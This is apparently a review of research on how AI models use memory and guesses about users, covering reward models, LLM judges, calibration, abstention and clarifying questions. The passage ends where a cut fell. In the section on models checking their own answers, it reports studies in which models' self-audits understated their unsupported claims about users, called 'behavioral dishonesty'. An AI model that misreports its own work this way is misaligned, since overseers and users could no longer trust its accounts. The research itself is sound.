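*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of their recent requests. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine notes about the participant and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answer twice, once with the notes and once without.

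The model's instructions for using the notes were conservative (only if they would meaningfully improve the answer), ordinary (where relevant) or aggressive (whenever possible). Participants saw the two answers side by side, without labels showing which had used memory, and chose the one they would rather receive. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

| Instructions or model | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
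|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 30.7% | 9.8% |

The three-point gap under ordinary instructions could easily be due to chance. The 15-point gap under aggressive instructions is more likely to be real, and it fits the steady fall in support for memory from the first row to the third. The differences between models are even larger. Participants tended to prefer answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude but not from Gemini, so the overall figures are a poor guide to any one assistant.

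Two examples show how notes can improve an answer or make it worse. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The notes mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy, so the assistant with memory could suggest one film per evening, while the assistant without memory had to ask what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another participant had a presentation to finish, and the assistant with memory recommended starting at noon because a note listed noon as the user's most productive time. That participant thought the answer without memory was much better, but gave no reason.

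These percentages don't show how often memory helps or hurts across all of someone's requests, because an LLM screened 100 pairs of answers per person and kept the 15 in which memory had made the most substantial difference. Screening made the comparisons more informative, but in the other 85 pairs the two answers were presumably more alike and preferences would have been weaker.

People were also not entirely consistent. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

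### Predicting those preferences

The researchers then tested how well automatic graders could predict the participants' choices, using only the 291 pairs in which someone had called one answer much better. One grader was a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would.

| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memory | 55.0% |
| Reward model that sees the notes | 52.9% |
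| Reward model that doesn't see the notes | 58.8% |
| LLM judge (GPT-5.2) | 58.1% |
| LLM judge with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Learned model, features about memory only | 62.5% |
| Learned model, other features only | 67.0% |
| Learned model, all features | 72.8% |

The learned model compares the two answers on twelve features, such as length and whether the notes justify what the answer assumes about the user. It learns from other participants' choices how much weight, w, to give each feature, x:

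P(prefers the answer with memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

The number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights, and both counted in an answer's favour. Much of the model's success therefore comes from what people like in any answer. Features about memory still added nearly six points, with unwarranted assumptions about the user counting against an answer.

The 55.0% baseline is also fairly easy to beat without reading the answers. The paper's figures for each model imply that choosing the answer with memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the one without for Gemini, would be right 64% of the time, though this rule benefits from hindsight.

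The paper describes 72.8% as close to the 73.9% consistency of people's own strong preferences. That figure isn't a ceiling, though. If people have a steady preference but depart from it at random in 15.4% of judgments, two judgments will agree 73.9% of the time:

0.846² + 0.154² ≈ 0.739

A perfect predictor of the steady preference would then be right about 85% of the time, so there may be considerable room for improvement.

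The automatic graders were also consistently biased towards answers that used memory. Participants chose the answer with memory in 45.0% of the 291 pairs, but the LLM judge chose it in 67.2% and the reward model in 81.1%. When the researchers hid the notes from the reward model, it chose the answer with memory in 19.6% of pairs. Seeing the notes evidently made it favour answers that mentioned them. A developer who trained an assistant to score well with such a grader would teach it to use memory more than people want.

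### Why LLM judges misread personalization

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on planted errors. Each of its 403 scenarios has a long conversation, a new request, one good answer and one answer with a single error. In one scenario, the user first insists on online only and later prefers a mix of online and in-person, but the bad answer still follows the online-only rule. The judge gets one answer at a time and must classify its use of the user's information as proper, too little or too much.

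On 100 of the scenarios, two people identified 94.4% of the answers that used too little information. The best model in the published results, Kimi K2.5, identified 63.9%. Kimi did better than people on answers that used too much (70% against 56%), but it also flagged 26% of the good answers as flawed, compared with 5.5% for people.

Judges often noticed that something was wrong but mistook the problem for its opposite. Across all scenarios, they labelled 26.6% of the answers that used too little information as using too much. If a developer used these labels to reduce over-personalization, the assistant might learn to ignore even more of what its users had told it.

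Highlighting the relevant passage for the judges helped only slightly, so finding it was not their main difficulty. They did far better when they saw the good and bad answers side by side, picking the good one 89.0% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, the good one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. But a side-by-side choice doesn't identify the kind of error, and in real use there may be no good answer to compare with.

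Language models wrote the conversations and answers. The answer key is open to some dispute. When people decided for themselves how much each piece of information should matter, they agreed with the key 86% of the time.

### Which errors each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge rates one answer | Some clear misuse of facts in the judge's prompt | Answers that only sound personal, and information the answer should have used |
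| Random preferences, as in APM | Generic and stereotyped answers | Preferences applied to the wrong request |
| No history | Answers that would be as good for anyone | Wrong inferences that change the answer |
| A random user's history | A system that does as well with anyone's history | A system that has learned only the user's usual subjects |
| A similar user's history | Group averages that pass for knowledge of a person | Errors that affect both users |
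| One preference in two situations, as in PairPref | A real preference in the wrong place | A preference the system inferred wrongly to begin with |
| Users compare answers to their own requests | Personalization that people don't want | Missing warnings and false claims that users don't notice |

A tester can change a user's history to see whether it affects the answer, but needs a separate record of what the user wants to tell whether the effect is right. Suppose an assistant still treats the woman with the lasagne as vegan. Its list of Lisbon restaurants for her will change if the tester removes her history, and again if the tester replaces it with someone else's. Without a record of what she eats, both changes look like successful personalization. If she saw the lists made with and without her history side by side, she could choose the one with seafood restaurants.

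## Whether a model knows when it is guessing

An assistant can't run these tests on itself during a conversation, but it could estimate how likely its guess about the user is to be right. It could then treat uncertain guesses differently from confident ones, though this only works if the estimates are reliable.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each guess's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25.

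Suppose an assistant makes ten guesses about a user with 90% confidence, and six are right:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If it makes the same guesses with 60% confidence, the score improves:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

A second measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups guesses by stated confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

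| Confidence in the ten guesses | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten, six right | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 60% in all ten, six right | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80% in five (four right), 40% in five (two right) | 0.20 | 0 |

The last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but only the last helps an assistant decide which guesses to use. The last row has a better Brier score, but both rows have the same ECE.

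### Predicting likes on a Luxembourg news site

Readers of RTL.lu, a news site in Luxembourg, can like or dislike each other's comments. For *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), Schwager, Münker and colleagues had language models predict these reactions. A model was given at least three of a reader's earlier reactions, and sometimes dozens, along with a new comment, and answered 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to those two answers as a measure of its confidence. They compared the models with a simple rule that uses only the reader's share of likes so far. Under this rule, someone who has liked seven of ten comments has a 70% chance of liking the next.

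The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 readers. The trained models in the table had practised on the reactions of 3,247 other readers.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's share of likes so far | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3B | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 | 66% | 65% |
| Ministral 8B | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
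| Ministral 3B, trained | 70.9% | 0.188 | 0.009 | 73% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B, trained | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

Without training, both models would have got a better Brier score by giving a probability of 50% every time. The larger model was more accurate but more overconfident, and its confidence was almost as high for wrong predictions as for right ones. Training fixed most of these problems.

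Even the simple rule did worse than using the base rate for all readers. About 61% of the reactions in the data were likes, so giving every reader a 61% chance of liking every comment would score about 0.24. The rule does worse because a share based on three or four reactions is so unreliable.

The untrained 8B model became more accurate and less confident when given longer histories. Because it had been overconfident, both changes would have brought it closer to calibration, though Schwager and colleagues present this as a sign that accuracy and confidence don't move together.

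These are two small models from one family, working mostly in Luxembourgish and without the articles that the comments were about. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time with no training, but Google doesn't disclose the probabilities needed to check its calibration. Calibration is also harder to check for an assistant that writes a list of restaurants, because it never outputs a single 1 or 0 for "this user is vegan". A developer would have to ask the model that question separately.

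More information about a person can also make a model's estimates worse. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by an average of 33 percentage points with little context and 47 points with more.

### User models with room for doubt

A system can also build doubt into the user model itself. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, note that earlier methods place each user at a single point in a space of tastes. Their system gives each user a centre and a spread, which it works out from pairs of answers between which the user has chosen. Each choice yields its own estimate and variance, and the clearer ones count for more:

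centre = sum of (estimate / variance) / sum of (1 / variance)

new variance = 1 / sum of (1 / variance)

On an invented scale, positive numbers mean that a user likes detail. One clear choice suggests +2 with a variance of 1, and an ambiguous one suggests −1 with a variance of 4. Combining the two gives a centre of (2 − 0.25) / 1.25 = 1.4 and a variance of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

To predict which of two new answers the user will prefer, the system scores both answers on several styles and weights each style by how well it matches the user. If the styles disagree about which answer is better, the system moves its prediction towards 50%. For example, a score difference that would normally give one answer an 88% chance of being preferred gives it a 78% chance when the variance between styles is 4.

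The researchers compared its calibration with that of a model that predicts the same preferences for everyone. On PRISM, a collection of real people's preferences among chatbot answers, expected calibration error fell from 0.084 to 0.027 and the Brier score from 0.240 to 0.224. Accuracy rose only from 60% to 62%. The system was well calibrated mostly because its confidence was low, which is appropriate when users have had fewer than six conversations on average. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from representing doubt, since the other model didn't personalize. On one of two tests with summaries, calibration got slightly worse.

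The formula for the spread also has the weakness that every new choice makes the spread smaller, even one that contradicts the others. In the example, the two choices point in opposite directions, yet the formula gives a more certain estimate than it did after the clear choice alone.

A measure of uncertainty is useful if it shows where personalization is likely to fail. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) found some evidence that such a measure can do this. Its method keeps a range of plausible preferences for each simulated user, and its personalized answers won more often when that range was narrower, though the link was weak for story writing.

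### Models checking their own answers

Another approach is to have an assistant review its own answer. In MirageBench, the test of claims about invented users, Sun and colleagues gave each model its answer and the user's three remarks, and asked it to list every claim it had made about the user and label each one grounded, reasonable, stereotype or fabricated. The table compares the over-inference rates from these self-audits with those from the independent LLM judge for six of the twelve models.

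| Model | Over-inference rate, self-audit | Over-inference rate, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models with lower self-reported over-inference tended to show more of it. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between reported and observed over-inference was −0.60, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed.

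Twelve models are very few for such a claim. To see how much the result depends on which models were included, the researchers used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing twelve models at random from the twelve, allowing repeats, and recalculating the correlation. This gave an interval from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes the possibility of no relationship. Removing Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini shrinks the correlation to −0.33. Also removing the two DeepSeek models, which reported the next-lowest rates, turns it slightly positive. The data are enough to show that a low self-reported rate is no evidence that a model is careful, but not that it is evidence of carelessness.

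Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label their own claims. Suppose two models write the same answer, in which five of ten claims lack support. A strict model might flag six claims and a lenient one only one, so their self-reported rates would be 60% and 10% for the same answer. Differences in strictness alone would only make the self-reports uninformative. They could explain a negative correlation only if strict models also write more cautiously, which the researchers think is plausible but didn't test.

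Self-audits were more useful for comparing one model's answers with each other. For each model, the researchers split about 900 answers into those the judge scored above the median for over-inference and the rest. They calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random answer from the worse half has a higher self-reported rate than a random answer from the better half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The results ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus, and eight of the twelve models reached at least 0.75.

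That is a moderately good signal, but it may be easier to achieve than it sounds. The 900 answers came from six kinds of request, and descriptions of the user's home contained far more over-inference than gift ideas did. A model could therefore do better than chance just by flagging more claims in the descriptions of homes. The figures also cover only whole answers. The model and the judge each made their own list of claims (GPT-5.5 listed about 34 per answer, the judge 12), so the researchers couldn't check whether self-audits pick out the right claims within an answer, as an assistant would need to do before saving a note.

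A model may also judge an answer too leniently because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in answers to multiple-choice questions. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model. When asking a model to check its answer, it may therefore help to present the answer as someone else's work, or to have another model check it.

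### Being asked and acting

Sun and colleagues also asked the models directly what they could reasonably infer from the three remarks. The models had to mark each item as stated or inferred and briefly explain their reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these items wrong, depending on the model. When answering the six requests, the same models over-inferred in 35% to 49% of their claims.

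The two settings differ in more than honesty, so comparing them doesn't establish that models knowingly make unsupported claims, though Sun and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write of "behavioral dishonesty". A model that lists inferences can stop when it runs out of good ones, or fill the list with items that merely restate the remarks, but a letter of recommendation has to contain achievements, whatever the model can infer. Having to explain each item may also improve the list. And an inference that the judge calls wrong doesn't necessarily lack support.

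The gap does show that models can keep to the evidence when that is the task. An assistant could therefore first list what the user's remarks support and then write from that list. Cahyono's fix for short answers similarly used a list of the points a user must know. The letter would then have blanks where the achievements belong, which the user could fill in. A list alone may not be enough, though, since models in PairPref often chose the right ready-made reply and then wrote an answer that misused the preference. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) offers a way to find where this goes wrong, by measuring a model's decision to apply or suppress each preference separately from the answer it writes.

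### A list of what is missing

In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tried a prompt that marks which facts about the user are missing. It has six headings, covering the user's body, time, consequences, past, roles and feelings. Under each is either a fact about the user or the word "unknown". They tested the prompt with 10 invented people and 30 requests for advice, such as whether to start training for a marathon. Five models answered each request in four conditions: with or without a short summary of the person, and with or without the headings. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

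| What the model received | Answers with invented information | Relevant unknowns mentioned | Harmful advice | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 0.3% | 2.0 | 14% | 3.2 |
| Headings, all unknown | 0.1% | 4.5 | 5% | 3.1 |
| Summary of the person | 6.5% | 1.6 | 9% | 3.6 |
| Summary under the headings | 2.7% | 3.3 | 5% | 3.4 |

The summary made answers more useful and less often harmful, but it also led models to invent more and mention fewer unknowns. Some of the drop in unknowns is natural, because the summary supplied part of the missing information. The inventions are harder to excuse, although the prompt that included the summary may have encouraged them by also telling models to use it to personalize their advice.

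Adding the headings reduced inventions for all five models. The effect was large for Qwen3-235B (from 11.7% to 4.0%) but small for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 3.7% to 2.3%, or about 11 answers to 7). The increase in mentions of unknowns is weaker evidence, because a prompt that uses the word "unknown" so often would almost certainly cause it.

In one case, a 67-year-old man in remission from prostate cancer wanted help with a letter telling his doctor that he was refusing recommended vaccines. With the summary alone, Claude noted his cancer and wrote the letter. With the headings, it withheld the letter and asked whether his oncologist had given an opinion. Litvak and Liu count this as an improvement, and medically it probably is. But the man had said that he had done his research and accepted the risks, so he might find the question presumptuous. The test couldn't show whether he would, because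 no real users took part.

### Leaving the guess out

Abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is too thin. In personalization, abstaining needn't disappoint the user, because an assistant can leave out the guess and still give a good general answer.

Abstaining is useful if a system's confidence separates its good guesses from its bad ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with its learned model of people's preferences. Accuracy rose from 72.8% over all cases to 83.7% over the half the model was most confident about and 88.8% over the most confident quarter. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on the remaining three quarters. A developer could follow the model's predictions in the confident cases and use a cautious default in the others.

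That model had learned from people's actual choices. Language models without such training often fail to abstain even when given the option. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested models on clinical questions, even the better ones chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40% of the cases where it was correct. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also fail to abstain on questions that lack necessary details. Instructing models to abstain helped, but according to the paper, instructions probably cannot make up for an inability to reason about uncertainty.

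Models can also abstain for the wrong reasons. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an extra option can lead a model to say it can't answer a question it can solve. An assistant whose prompt keeps mentioning doubt might therefore ignore what its user has plainly told it. Any test of abstention should include cases where the evidence is sufficient.

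### When to act on a guess

How confident an assistant needs to be depends on what it stands to gain or lose for the user. Suppose that acting on a guess brings a benefit b if the guess is right and a cost c if it is wrong, both compared with leaving it out. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected gain is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when:

p > c / (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 4, the assistant should act only when p is above 4/5, or 80%. In the vegan example, one recipe request gave 24% and two independent requests gave 76%, so neither would justify leaving seafood restaurants off the Lisbon list. If a user might have a nut allergy, though, leaving nuts out of a recipe does little harm and could prevent a serious reaction. The threshold can then be very low. With b at 100 and c at 1, a 1% chance is enough.

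The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. In the Brier example, six of the ten guesses were right. An assistant that is 90% confident in each guess will act on all ten and score 6 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −10. One that is 60% confident in each will act on none and score 0.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the same rule in the instructions for language model tests. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is 4 points when t is 80%.

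An assistant can also act on a guess openly. Instead of silently leaving out seafood, it could write "If you're eating vegan, try the first two; the others also serve fish". Say that this hedged version brings half a point if the user is vegan, because she has more to read, and costs half a point if she isn't. The expected gains are then:

| Chance that she is vegan | Silent use | Hedged use | Leaving it out |
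|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | −2.8 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 76% | −0.2 | +0.26 | 0 |
| 95% | +0.75 | +0.45 | 0 |

With these invented values, leaving the guess out is best below 50%, hedging is best between 50% and 87.5%, and using the guess without saying so is best above that. Hedging also lets her notice the guess and correct it. The real values are hard to know, and they vary between users and requests.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derived thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar when it was high. Horvitz points out that the thresholds should depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task,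 so the program should need more confidence to act. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

LookOut also handled doubt by "doing less" but doing it correctly, as Horvitz describes it. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. An assistant unsure about a user's diet can similarly list restaurants that serve both vegan food and fish.

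## Choosing what to ask before answering

LookOut, Microsoft's scheduling program, asked its user a question when it could neither act on its guess nor dismiss it. In a cold start, a system has little basis for a guess, so it could ask about much more, but people soon tire of answering. Designers of recommender systems had to decide what to ask long before AI assistants existed.

### Which films to ask about

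MovieLens, a film recommender run by the research group GroupLens, needed ratings from each newcomer before it could recommend anything. According to GroupLens' *onboarding new users in recommender systems*, newcomers once had to rate 15 films, which usually took over five minutes, and some people gave up before reaching the home page.

Rashid, Albert and colleagues compared ways of choosing which films to ask new users to rate in *Getting to Know You* (2002). They point out that a food recommender learns little by asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do. It is also little use for a travel recommender to ask whether someone liked Burkina Faso, since most people haven't been there.

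Entropy measures how uncertain a reply is, and so how much information it carries. If the reply is "like" with probability p and "dislike" otherwise, then:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result is 1 bit when both replies are equally likely and 0 when the reply is certain. Multiplying it by the chance that the user has seen the film gives the information the system can expect to gain by asking. The films in this table are invented.

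| Film | Users who have seen it | Viewers who like it | Entropy | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hit that nearly everyone likes | 60% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| An obscure film that divides opinion | 2% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| A well-known film that divides opinion | 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When Rashid and colleagues tried choosing films by entropy alone in a pilot, two users had to look through several hundred films each before they found ten to rate. In the main trial, newcomers saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Of the 351 who started, 49 gave up. The rest needed an average of 1.9 pages when the site showed popular films, 4.0 when it combined popularity with entropy, and 7.0 with the site's old method, which picked most films at random. The 7.0 figure is less comparable because only people who declined to try an experimental method got the old one.

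Another method chose films similar to those the newcomer had already rated. It took 2.3 pages, and in a test on past ratings it found the most films that people had seen. But it led to worse recommendations than choosing by popularity, possibly because the films it chose were often of the same kind. If someone has already rated one *Star Trek* film, for example, ratings of the others may add little. In that test, about eight ratings of randomly chosen films were roughly as useful as 57 ratings of similar ones.

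### What a question is worth

A reply can be informative and still make no difference to the answer. If every restaurant an assistant might suggest serves both fish and vegan food, it doesn't need to know what the user eats. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, therefore measures a question by its expected value of information:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the reply − expected result of the best action now

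In the earlier Lisbon list example, silently acting on the guess that the user is vegan scores 1 if the guess is right and −4 if it is wrong, and a neutral answer scores 0. If the assistant asks and gets a reliable reply, it scores 1 when she is vegan and 0 when she isn't, so the expected score from asking is p, the probability that she is vegan. The last column also allows for the hedged answer, which scores 0.5 if she is vegan and −0.5 if she isn't.

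| Chance that she is vegan | Best result without asking | Result after asking | Value of the question | Value if the assistant can also hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Without hedging, the question is most valuable at 80%, where acting on the guess and leaving it out are equally good. Below 80%, asking gains a benefit the assistant would otherwise miss, and above 80% it prevents a mistake the assistant would otherwise risk. Hedging already secures part of that benefit, so it lowers the question's maximum value to 0.50.

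Asking also takes effort from the user, who has to read the question, think and reply. If we subtract 0.3 from the question's value for that effort, the assistant should ask when the chance is between 30% and 92.5%. One lasagne request gave 24%, which is too low to justify a question, but two independent requests gave 76%, which is high enough. Unreliable replies also make a question less valuable. If one reply in ten is wrong, the value at 80%, before subtracting the user's effort, falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

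Boutilier goes further and treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of planning when the true situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is what the user wants. At each step the system either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or makes its decision and stops. It looks for the best plan for the whole conversation, because choosing each question on its own merits can produce a worse plan.

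In Boutilier's example, six possible outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring ones at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system hasn't identified which two. It can choose a safe alternative worth about 0.75, or bet on any neighbouring pair and get one of the two at random. A question about one outcome narrows the possibilities to two pairs at best. Betting on one of those pairs is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.50 if the other pair is right, or 0.725 on average, which is still less than 0.75.

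No single question can change the decision, so a system that evaluates questions one at a time asks nothing and takes the safe alternative. But two or three questions together identify the right pair, which is worth 0.95, and the deduction of 0.02 per question comes to at most 0.06. An assistant's question can therefore be worth asking because of the next question it makes possible.

Finding the best plan is much harder than stating the problem. Boutilier's program used approximations, and in these early tests it often got stuck in loops or asked questions that made no sense.

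### Letting the user react to a proposal

People don't always know what matters to them until they see an example. In critiquing, a method from recommender systems, the system makes a proposal, the user says what is wrong with it, and the system tries again. A user who didn't think to mention a budget may notice that the suggested restaurants are expensive.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to critiquing. A model had to summarize a text for a simulated user with three hidden preferences, and had up to ten turns to find them. In one version, the user only answered the model's questions. In the other, the model also showed a draft with each question, and the user could answer the question or comment on the draft. The table gives the share of conversations in which a summary met all three preferences.

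| Text | Claude 3.5 Haiku, questions only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with drafts | GPT-4o mini, questions only | GPT-4o mini, with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 78% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Wikipedia articles | 67% | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | 80% | 96% | 64% | 100% |

One text was about an injured stray dog. The model asked whether to add details about the dog's treatment or its prospects, but the user ignored the question and asked for more about the fundraising for its care. Answering the model's question might not have revealed that preference.

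The drafts made the task easier for the model but not for the user, who had to read a summary at every turn. Conversations were no shorter in four of the six comparisons. The simulated user also knew exactly what it wanted and never lost patience, and Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real people would stay so involved. Critiquing a draft depends on users noticing the problem, and they could easily miss that the Lisbon list has no seafood restaurants.

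### When asking makes the answer worse

Language models can ask about anything, but they don't necessarily ask useful questions or make good use of the replies. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated users to ten existing tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. These users differ in how they want an answer explained. One might want plain language and reassurance, while another might want technical terms. Each user cares about only a few of the 20 to 25 attributes that could matter, and mentions them only if the model asks.

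An LLM judge scores how well the answer fits each preference that the user has, and the scores count in proportion to how much the user cares about each one. The researchers compared answers written without asking, answers written after up to five questions, and answers written with the full list of preferences:

improvement = 100 × (score after asking − score without asking) / (score with full list − score without asking)

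A result of 100 means asking worked as well as having the full list, and a negative result means asking did harm. The study covered 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2024 and 2025. Of the 210 combinations of model and test, 61 (29%) had a negative result. Each result summarizes many conversations, so this doesn't mean that 29% of conversations went wrong. Even the best combination closed only about 40% of the gap.

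Li and colleagues suggest that models overcorrected by changing parts of their answers that had already suited the user. They also blame too few questions. The models asked an average of 1.48 questions when they could have asked five, and those that asked more tended to produce answers that fit the user better (a correlation of 0.445).

But asking too few questions can be only part of the explanation. When the researchers made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more made answers fit users' preferences better in social reasoning but worse in mathematics and science. Adapting an answer to preferences also seems to interfere with solving the problem. Models got 65.2% of the problems right without asking, 60.1% after asking and 61.8% when given the full list of preferences. Models given the list had nothing to ask but still showed two-thirds of the drop seen after asking,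 so the difficulty lay mostly in meeting the preferences.

The simulated preferences may not be very realistic. The benchmark used language models to label which attributes mattered to each user. Three people checked a sample in which half the attributes were labeled relevant, and the labels apparently matched their majority view only 61.5% of the time. Guessing would have matched it about half the time.

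### General questions first

An assistant can waste questions by getting too specific too early, as a film recommender would if it asked about one *Star Trek* film after another. In another test by Tsaknakis and colleagues, a simulated user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine and the kind of restaurant, then uncovered the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B also began with cuisine, but after the user mentioned Indian food, it asked about regions of India, dishes from the region the user named, and festivals before reaching dietary restrictions on its fifth question.

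When users had three hidden preferences, the four small models in this test met all of them in about 90% of conversations on medical care but in only 20% to 50% on shopping. Two of the most common errors, which better questions wouldn't fix, were neglecting a preference later in the conversation after finding it and following a preference only in part.

Google researchers have tried to train a model to ask general questions first. The method in Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, borrows an idea from image generators that learn by removing noise from spoiled pictures. It works backwards from a complete profile of someone's taste in films:

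1. A large model sorts the profile from general to specific, for example from genres through humour to favourite directors.
2. It writes a question that would reveal each piece of information.
3. The software deletes the most specific piece and stores the shortened profile together with the question that would recover what is missing.
4. It repeats this until the profile is empty.
5. A smaller model trains on the stored pairs, so it learns which question to ask next given what it already has.

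The trained model started with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions, first about genre and decade, for example, and later about details such as special effects. The researchers compared the profile it gathered with the user's true profile using ROUGE, a measure of overlapping wording. The score rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after.

The improvement may come from the model learning what a film profile in this dataset typically contains, rather than from the order of the questions. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same questions in random order. Matching the original profile's wording also doesn't guarantee better recommendations.

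### Predicting replies to questions nobody asked

A recommender doesn't need a rating for every film, because tastes tend to go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, applied the same reasoning to the way people like things explained. Their system, CAPE, was tested on simulated users from PrefDisco and works in five steps:

1. Before it meets any new user, CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences occur together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often also want worked examples.
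2. It starts with the average preferences of those users as its estimate for the newcomer.
3. It picks a question, such as how much the user wants a conversational tone on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. It uses the reply to revise its estimates of all the other preferences, then picks the next question.
5. After five questions, it predicts the full profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes this to a language model that writes the answer.

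One way to pick the question is by information gain, the amount of uncertainty about the user that the reply should remove:

I(v; z | h) = H(z | h) − E[H(z | h, v)]

Here z is the kind of user, h is the replies so far, v is the reply to the possible next question, H is entropy, and E is the average over the replies the user might give.

Suppose that a user is equally likely to be casual or formal, and that 90% of casual users want humour, compared with 10% of formal users. The entropy of the user's type is then 1 bit. Either answer to a question about humour makes one type 90% likely, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. If 70% of both types want worked examples, a question about those has a gain of 0.

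The reply about humour also helps to predict preferences that the assistant didn't ask about. Suppose 80% of casual users and 20% of formal users like explanations in the form of stories. Before the question, the chance that this user likes them was 50%. If the user wants humour, it rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. One was only told to ask good questions. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different questions and gets a reward based on how well the final answer suits the user. The table shows how far each method closed the gap between a generic answer and one written from the user's true profile.

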